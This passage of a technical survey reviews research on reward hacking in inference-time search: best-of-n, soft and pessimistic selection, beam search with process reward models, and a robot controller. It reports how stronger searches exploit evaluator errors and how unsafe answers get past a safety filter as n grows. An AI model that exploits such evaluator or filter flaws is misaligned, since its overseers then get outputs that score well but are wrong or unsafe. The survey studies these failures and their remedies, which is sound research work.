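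The theory also covers distributions other than the normal. The highest of many draws, suitably rescaled, tends toward one of three standard distributions, depending on whether the original distribution has a light tail, a heavy tail or an upper limit. Yano and colleagues compare the top scores of the two groups in each case. Under this analysis, heavy-tailed scores do no harm if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

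Even while accuracy rises toward 100%, an imperfect evaluator slows progress. If half the answers are correct, best-of-n with a perfect evaluator fails only about once in a thousand attempts at n = 10. With an imperfect evaluator, it still fails about 3% of the time at n = 1,000 if the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 1 apart.

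Khalaf and colleagues find the same four patterns without dividing answers into right and wrong. They also state that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true value either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as the search gets stronger. This is true if average true value also turns at most once as proxy score rises, but not in general. In the example of the buggy evaluator, suppose that the buggy options vary in true value as much as the others and that each scores 10 points too high. Average true value then rises to about 1.6 at n = 100, falls to about 0.6 near n = 2,500 and recovers to about 1.1 at n = 10,000, because by then the search usually has several buggy options and picks one of the better ones.

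### The experiments and the stopping rule

Yano and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial, normally distributed scores, where accuracy followed all four predicted patterns. They then used 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, drawn from three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. For each pairing, they scored 10,000 answers with six reward models.

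In the three combinations of model and problem set for which they report detailed statistics, correct answers always scored higher on average, and for most reward models the scores of incorrect answers also varied more. For example, the reward model RAMO gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems an average score of −2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and its incorrect answers an average of −4.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Putting these pooled figures into the formula gives a crossover near 20. About 71% of all the problems they analyzed met the condition for a rise followed by a fall.

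Yet average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to the largest search, n = 8,192. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3%. On the subset of problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 16.3% by n = 256 and then fell to 3.7%. The condition is therefore much more common than an overall decline within 8,192 draws. Many crossovers may lie beyond that range, and gains on other problems can hide the losses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a much earlier overall decline with a different reward model, from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512.

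The collapse at the largest n is also less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers simulated each search on a problem by drawing from the same pool of 10,000 answers, so a draw of 8,192 usually includes the highest-scoring answer in the pool. Accuracy on that problem then depends mostly on whether this one answer is correct, and repeating the simulation 1,000 times doesn't change which answer it is.

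The *stopping rule* is meant to end a search before drawing more candidates makes the result worse, without knowing which answers are correct. As scores come in, the system fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the system estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates, though never before 32. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

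At n = 8,192, the rule raised accuracy on the reward-hacking problems from 3.7% to 7.9% with the 1.7B Skywork model. It reduced sampling by about 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 37.3%. With another reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on the reward-hacking problems rose from 5.7% to 11.6%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 34.3% to 35.0%. However, the rule recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On the Skywork model's reward-hacking problems, stopping every search at n = 32 would have given 15.8% accuracy. One likely reason is that n* can lie well past the peak in accuracy.

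Incorrect answers had a higher average score than correct ones on about 11% of problems, and the rule can then also treat the incorrect answers as correct. This can end a search that would have recovered with more candidates, but only about 1.4% of problems met the conditions for that. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two averages reduced that share to 0.4%.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that scores are normally distributed. On one set of mathematics problems, with the 1.7B Skywork model, a normal curve passed a standard test of fit for 45% of the sets of correct answers and only 23% of the sets of incorrect ones. Even a curve that fits most of the scores well can be wrong about the top few in ten thousand, which determine the result of a large search. Yano and colleagues also limit their claims to problems with verifiable answers and leave open-ended tasks,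 such as essays and advice, to future work.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers commonly judge an evaluator by how often it prefers the better of two answers. The table applies that test to four imaginary evaluators with normal scores, when half of all answers are correct:

| Gap between means (μc − μw) | Spread, correct | Spread, incorrect | Correct answer wins a random pair | Accuracy of best-of-3,000 |
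| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 73% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 71% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 54% | Over 99% |

The first three evaluators are almost equally accurate on random pairs, but their accuracy under a strong search ranges from 98% to 12%. The fourth is barely better than chance on pairs but is the most accurate under a strong search, because only correct answers receive its highest scores. Random pairs mostly test the middle of the score distribution, while a strong search returns answers from the upper tail. To find out how an evaluator will behave in a search over thousands of candidates, a developer has to check the answers that win such searches.

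## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

Having people check the winners of large searches is expensive because detecting a small drop in quality takes a great many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of people. They treated its scores as the true reward, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and ran best-of-n against the smaller ones. Later studies of best-of-n still build on their results.

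### The gold-standard experiments

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the *gold* reward model, had 6 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They shifted and scaled the scores so that unselected answers averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

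Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which they computed from n with the usual best-of-n formula. The average gold score of the selected answers closely followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downward. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

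Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The average gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 150. The peak score is 1, which is one standard deviation above the average for unselected answers. The score falls to about 0.7 at n = 60,000 and returns to zero only near n = 24 million. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from n = 150 to n = 24 million. Because d grows slowly with n, a modest improvement in a reward model can move the start of the decline beyond any practical n.

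Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They expect β to mostly reflect extremal Goodhart, which involves answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They think ordinary selection for noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

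Larger reward models had smaller values of β and reached higher peaks, and both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

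A larger language model gained less from the search because its unselected answers were already better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error on held-out comparisons perform equally well at n = 1,000. By contrast, the evaluators in the previous section were similarly accurate on pairs but performed very differently under search. The results may differ because all the proxies here had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of errors. Reward models from different developers may not make such similar errors.

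The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the winner at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

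### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so by its standard the largest search had found the best answer, though a person would probably disagree. The experiments compare the proxy only with the gold model, so they cannot measure how far the gold model itself departs from what people want.

Human judges would not remove this problem entirely, because they also make mistakes that a search can exploit. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. If an experiment uses human judges as its standard, an answer that fools them counts as a success.

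The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, since both were versions of GPT-3. If both score confident answers too highly, a search that selects for confidence will appear to raise the true reward. Unlike human raters, who disagree with one another, the gold model always gave the same label to the same pair. The experiments therefore show that the gold score can rise and then fall along a simple curve, but the values of n at which this happened do not carry over to reward models trained on human choices.

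### Coverage and the choice of n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well best-of-n can do when the reward model has a given average error. They write ε for its root-mean-square error on ordinary, unselected answers. They use *coverage* to describe how readily the language model produces good answers. Imagine an ideal system that returns only good answers and gives answer y with probability t(y), while the language model gives it with probability p(y). Then

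C = the average of t(y)/p(y), taken over the ideal system's answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time. An ideal system that returned only those correct answers, in the same proportions, would produce each one 50 times as often, so C is 50. A low C means good coverage.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the average reward of best-of-n falls short of the ideal system's by at most about

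C·log(1/ε²)/n + ε√n,

ignoring constant factors, once n is large enough that a good answer is likely to appear. The term with n in the denominator is the risk that no good answer turns up. The term ε√n comes from the reward model's errors. Since best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, it can multiply the average squared error by at most n, and the root-mean-square error by at most √n.

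Even a very accurate reward model can fail when n is large. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, and the reward model scores every other answer correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any large n there are cases with good coverage in which the shortfall is about ε√n. This worst-case result does not imply that every reward model fails at large n, and one whose errors never favor bad answers need not fail at all.

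The bound is smallest when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 300 if C = 50 and ε = 0.01. No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C. With C = 50 and ε = 0.001, that limit is about 0.007, while the best guarantee for best-of-n is about 0.037 (again ignoring constants and logarithms).

Best-of-n comes much closer to the limit if the ideal system raises no answer's probability by far more than the average factor. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong, as in the example with C = 50, because every correct answer's probability rises by the same factor. Setting n to about C·log(1/ε) is then nearly optimal. Developers rarely know C or ε for a particular prompt, so the best n is hard to find even though the theory explains why it exists.

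### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-n, the number of draws also determines how strongly the search trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β controls the caution and λ is whatever value makes the average weight equal 1. The system draws n answers, computes λ from their scores, and then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

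Suppose equal numbers of answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β = 0.2. Then λ is one-third, and the answers have weights of 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The system returns an answer that scores 0.8 in 58% of cases, 0.6 in 33% and 0.4 in 8%. Drawing more answers with the same mix of scores doesn't change these percentages. A smaller β would favor the top-scoring answers more.

For scores between 0 and 1, the weight cannot exceed 1/β + 1, which is 6 when β = 0.2. A worthless answer that normally appears once in 10,000 draws therefore appears at most six times in 10,000, however large n becomes. A quantilizer limits harm in the same way. Penalizing KL divergence, the more familiar approach, gives weights that grow exponentially with the score and could reach e^5, or about 150, at the same β.

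Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β and enough draws, the algorithm matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. Once n is large enough, more draws do not weaken the guarantee. True reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

They tested the algorithm with four reward models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. These are their results at n = 8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, on two of the three:

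| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Each figure is the change in accuracy compared with a single draw. The pessimistic method clearly prevented the loss with OASST on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws, which may be far from the best n. They suspect the gains are small because these answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case.

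The main practical difficulty is choosing β, because the best value depends on C and ε. If β is too large, the system loses most of the benefit of the search. Yu and colleagues add that the method penalizes all unusual answers, including good ones, and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues focus on finding the best search strength for a given reward model. They call the point where true reward peaks the *hacking threshold*, and they study two methods that control search strength more finely than changing n does.

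*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If two answers score 1 and 2, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at λ = 1 and a 98% chance at λ = 4. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If an overrated answer has the highest score, it is no longer certain to be picked, but it is still the most likely choice.

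*Best-of-Poisson* is best-of-n with a random number of draws, equal to 1 plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 15, it draws 16 answers on average. Because μ can be any positive number, the search strength can vary smoothly, whereas best-of-n jumps from one draw to two. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for evenly distributed scores, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. Training with a KL penalty aims for that optimum, so the method can imitate many differently trained models with little compute. Its efficiency at raising the proxy score does not protect the true reward, and it has its own hacking threshold.

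The HedgeTune algorithm searches for this threshold by tuning n, λ or μ. It recovered the threshold for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-n, it finds the best λ for a fixed n. If n is too small to reach the peak, it returns the best setting available.

HedgeTune relies on the result that true reward changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. The example of the buggy evaluator showed that this does not always hold. HedgeTune also needs answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, which suits mathematics problems with known solutions better than essays or advice, where the developer lacks true scores. Even with true scores, the sample has to contain enough of the answers with very high proxy scores that would win a large search.

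### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues try to identify which high scores are unreliable. They train a small network, the *predictor*, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a warning. Their method, which they call *caution*, subtracts this error from the reward:

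adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error.

The training requires prompts but no labels for right and wrong answers. Scoring an answer adds about as much compute as running the reward model.

They tested caution with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and n up to 512, after training the predictor only on GSM8K:

| Method | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
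| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the accuracy of the largest search by almost 10 points. Yu and colleagues describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but in their results it falls 1.5 points from its peak. The 15.5% improvement they report is relative and compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at n = 512.

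The penalty alone, which favors the most typical answer, did nearly as well on GSM8K as combining it with the reward model, and did better on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Much of caution's success may therefore come from ignoring a poor reward model. The same penalty could discard the best answer when that answer is unusual.

In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. They think it fell mainly because it ignored the required format, so the penalty probably didn't respond to the faulty arithmetic, and a wrong answer in a familiar style could still get through.

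Caution also seems to need a predictor that does poorly on unfamiliar answers. More elaborate predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network, an older technique for detecting novelty, raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.2% to 74.9% at best, while caution reached 81.0% in the same comparison.

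Developers can also score each answer with several reward models, look for disagreement, and use the average or lowest score. Suppose each of three models overrates a certain kind of bad answer 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overrate the same answer only once in a million. If they share the error, the rate stays at 1%. Shared errors are common enough that Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a weakness of their experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

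### Search behind a safety filter

Many systems also run a safety filter, which discards any answer it judges unsafe before the reward model ranks the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study filters that sometimes let an unsafe answer through. They call it *safety hacking* when the search returns such an answer.

How often this happens depends on the reward model as well as the filter. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that if very high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass than among the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 1 as n grows. This can happen even if the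 filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors.

The main experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and the Beaver reward model (7 billion parameters) ranked the rest. A separate classifier labeled answers as safe or unsafe. As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), the share fell to 6.8%.

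The answers, filter and safety labels were the same for both reward models, so the difference came from the ranking alone. At n = 256, the search had no safe answer to choose from in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver, and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher score. The safety labels came from a classifier, so some of the answers labeled unsafe may have been safe. But label errors could explain why one ranking got worse and the other better only if they favored one reward model's choices.

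As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues apply Huang and colleagues' pessimistic weighting to the answers that pass the filter. This limits how much the ranking can raise the share of unsafe answers, whatever the value of n. It kept that share closer to the baseline with Beaver. With Skywork, 8.7% of answers were unsafe at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n, because the weighting made less use of a ranking that favored safe answers. The weighting also cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has admitted, so a developer still needs a better filter.

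### Choosing actions for a robot

In the experiments so far, the language model wrote complete answers and the search chose among them once. A robot has to choose repeatedly, and each choice affects the situations it meets later. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) applies best-of-n to a robot in simulation, controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

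At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A verifier simulated five control steps of each and scored it, giving equal weight to progress on the task and to safety, such as not touching a nearby obstacle or human hand. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again, up to 40 times in an episode. The researchers introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulation, which either put objects in the wrong place, typically by about 10 cm in each direction, or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

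They ran 60 tasks ten times each. The pooled results, averaged over the three errors, are:

| Verifier | n | Task completed safely | Safety violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Imperfect | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, then, best-of-75 with a faulty verifier was slightly better than no search. The errors cost about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. With a perfect verifier, safe completion had already leveled off near 50% at n = 5. (A "perfect" verifier here predicts the next five steps correctly, which is not the same as knowing whether the whole task will succeed.)

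Some groups of tasks did much worse. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier that expected too strong a response from the arm, raising n from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked this group and the other striking cases after seeing the results, and the drop in safe completion was six episodes out of 50, which could be due to chance. But with 18 runs per task, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with a perfect verifier, so the effect is probably real for this group.

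It is still an unclear example of reward hacking, because the verifier's predicted reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with errors in object positions provide a clearer example. Over the same range of n, predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the reward from an accurate simulation of the chosen actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

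Khattar and colleagues also examined why the robot chose unsafe actions. Sometimes the verifier predicted a violation but the progress score outweighed it, which a stricter safety rule could prevent. At other times the verifier wrongly predicted that the action was safe, and no rule that relies on its predictions alone can filter out such actions. For the position errors, they took the same saved decisions and allowed only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. Unsafe choices rose from 95 when choosing among the first 5 proposals to 161 when choosing among all 75.

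The researchers tried soft best-of-n as a remedy at n = 75. With the best setting for each error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier predicted too weak a response, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it predicted too strong a response, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. Violations fell in all three cases. However, the best setting differed between errors, and they found it by trying several on the same tasks.

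They also used accurate simulations to refit the relative weights of safety and progress, and combined the new weights with soft selection. On the human-safety tasks with the large drop, this produced 43 safe completions out of 50 at n = 75, compared with 34 with the original weights. Refitting did not help in general. When the verifier expected too weak a response, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% on tasks not used for fitting. For position errors, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose slightly.

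### When declines appear

Among recent experiments with language models, the value of n at which results get worse varies greatly with the reward model:

| Reward model | Measure | Largest n | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4B | GSM8K accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | Falls from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% |
| OASST, 1.4B | GSM8K accuracy, Phi-3-Mini | 8,192 | 5.6% below a single draw |
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B and 1B | GSM8K accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | Rises, then falls |
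| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | Average accuracy in the tail-competition experiments | 8,192 | Still rising |
| Llama-RM, 3B, and ArmoRM, 7B | Accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, Phi-3-Mini | 8,192 | 12% to 42% above a single draw |
| Beaver, 7B | Unsafe answers that pass the filter | 256 | Rise from 9.1% to 13.4% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | Unsafe answers that pass the filter | 256 | Fall from 9.1% to 6.8% |

Small reward models, including recent ones, can therefore make a search worse within a few hundred draws, while several larger ones still clearly help at thousands. Size only partly explains this, since Beaver and the largest Skywork model are about equally large but gave different results, and the experiments used different language models and problems. Llama-RM and ArmoRM were each measured only at n = 8,192, so accuracy may have been higher at some smaller n. ArmoRM scored lower on MATH with best-of-n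 than with pessimistic sampling, which suggests that its accuracy had already peaked at a smaller n.

All these experiments used small, open language models, and most used problems with answers that a program can check. They give little direct evidence of the n at which a search would start to produce worse essays or advice. For such tasks, a developer would need people to compare the responses selected by small and large searches, ideally prompt by prompt, because the average can rise even as responses to some prompts get worse.

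## Beam and tree search over reasoning steps

Unlike best-of-n sampling, beam search and tree search score unfinished solutions. This can save a lot of computation because the search can drop a bad solution after its first step. But the evaluator must make many more judgments, often about text that is harder to judge.

### One round of beam search

Suppose a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The rise takes the price to $100 and the cut takes it to $75. A beam search of width two might begin with four possible first steps from a language model, which a process reward model then scores:

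| First step | Valid? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rise and the cut are equal, so they cancel | No | 0.71 |
| The total change is 25% − 25% = 0% | No | 0.66 |
| The rise takes the price to $100 | Yes | 0.62 |
| The final price is 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 | Yes | 0.58 |

The search keeps the top two steps and discards the others. It then generates two continuations of each remaining step, scores all four and again keeps two. The likely continuation is "The final price is $80", which may get a high score because it follows logically from the earlier mistake. Later rounds can't recover the discarded steps, so the search will return a wrong answer unless the language model corrects the mistake.

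Invalid steps outscored valid ones by at most 0.13, but that was enough for the search to discard every correct path. Best-of-four with the same openings would have finished all four solutions before comparing them, so it could still have chosen $75.

A beam of width four would have kept all four steps, but a wider beam also produces more wrong candidates for the evaluator to overrate.

### Beam width and the choice of score

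In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam widths from 1 to 4 with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test set had 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search generates k continuations of each of k partial solutions, so at width 4 it chooses among 16 candidates at every step, while at width 1 it has only one candidate and makes no selection.

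The researchers compared two scores. The first was *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Each model scored its own text, and the search favored low perplexity. This is cheap because it requires no separate evaluator. The second score came from a process reward model that estimated whether the latest step was correct. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
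| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen, process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama, process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points at width 4, Mistral lost 3.9 and Qwen stayed flat. With the process reward model, all three gained, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are less certain than the gains. Each loss is under 1.5 times its combined standard error, while each gain is about twice its own. (These standard errors include differences between subjects, so a subject-by-subject comparison might be more precise.)

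On one biology question, the search that scored candidates by perplexity chose a wrong answer over the right one by a margin of 0.009. The top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of the 2,770 biology selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such narrow margins in a small trial before widening the beam. This test is rough, because a narrow margin between two correct candidates does no harm.

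### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on how many candidates a search can usefully compare. They assume a pool of one correct candidate and n − 1 incorrect ones. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and every score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the incorrect candidates is then too high by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), for the same reason that the winning project in the earlier example was overrated. The limit is the pool size at which this overestimate equals Δ:

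n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

If Δ = σ, the limit is about 2.6 candidates. If Δ = 2.33σ, it is about 16, which corresponds to width 4.

The assumptions Dalal and colleagues make do not imply that a search beyond this limit will do worse than a single sample, although they expect it to. A random draw from a pool of 16 is correct 6% of the time. The top-scoring candidate in that pool is correct about 70% of the time when Δ = 2.33σ, where the limit is 16, and 26% of the time when Δ = σ, where the limit is far below 16. When Δ = σ and the pool is 100, the top-scoring candidate is correct 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw.

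The top pick beats a random draw at every pool size because, under these assumptions, candidates with higher scores are always more likely to be correct. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) similarly assume that higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones, and report that this held on mathematics and programming problems.

The drop from 26% to 8% comes from allowing only one correct candidate, however large the pool gets. A language model that writes a valid step one time in 16 would write about six valid steps in a pool of 100. The analysis by Yano and colleagues predicts steady improvement if the share of correct candidates is fixed and all scores are equally noisy. If a search gets worse as it widens, one of these assumptions must be false. For instance, wrong candidates may have more variable scores than right ones.

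The experiments don't test the formula either. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a limit of about two candidates for perplexity because using it brought no gain, and at least 16 for the process reward model because accuracy was still highest at width 4. They saw no overall decline with the process reward model, so they could not check where its turning point lies. Going further would have taken a lot of computing time, since a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one GPU.

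### Declines with a process reward model

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, observed a decline in accuracy as beam search widened. They used a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The search width, which set both the number of partial solutions and the number of continuations of each, ranged from 1 to 8. On MATH, which resembles the reward model's training data, beam search remained competitive. Accuracy started to fall at about width 5 on harder olympiad problems and at about width 3 on science questions. Each of these tests used only 100 problems, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

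Their main experiment used larger test sets and a fixed width of 5. It compared two scores for beam search. One multiplied together the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. The other came from a second network, which predicted how often continuations of a partial solution would reach the right answer. The table also includes the new method proposed by Fadeeva and colleagues:

| Method | MATH | Olympiad problems | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
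| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 38.7% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.0% |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, predicted success | 80.1% | 43.8% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| New method, strong guidance | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |

Outside mathematics, beam search guided by step correctness did worse than taking the model's first answer. Unfamiliar subjects can't be the only reason, because the second network was also trained on mathematics problems and its scores helped on all five test sets. The reason may also be that a step can be correct without making progress. A step that restates the problem contains no error and may score well, but it brings the solution no closer to an answer. The search guided by step correctness also generated about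 60% more text than the one guided by predicted success, which fits this explanation.

The new method multiplies the two scores and uses the product as the probability of accepting a proposed step. A step with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a 72% chance of acceptance. Raising this probability to a higher power makes the method stricter, and the last row of the table uses the tenth power. After five rejections in a row, the method picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote on the answer.

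Some of the improvement comes from the vote. Beam search that used predicted success and a vote averaged 60.7% over the five test sets, while the new method averaged 63.1%. The researchers tried four strengths of guidance on these test sets, though three of them beat every other method on average.

### Search compared with repeated sampling

Beam search can also do worse than sampling complete solutions independently. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two by the share of problems for which at least one returned solution was correct. Both methods returned the same number of complete solutions, but beam search generated far more text because it considered eight candidates for every partial solution it kept.

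On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), beam search with a process reward model was over 20 points ahead when each method returned one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

The next table breaks down the MATH results for one language model, DeepSeekMath 7B. Each figure is beam search's lead over repeated sampling in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which neither the language model nor the evaluators trained on level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH.

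| Evaluator | Solutions returned | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value function | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

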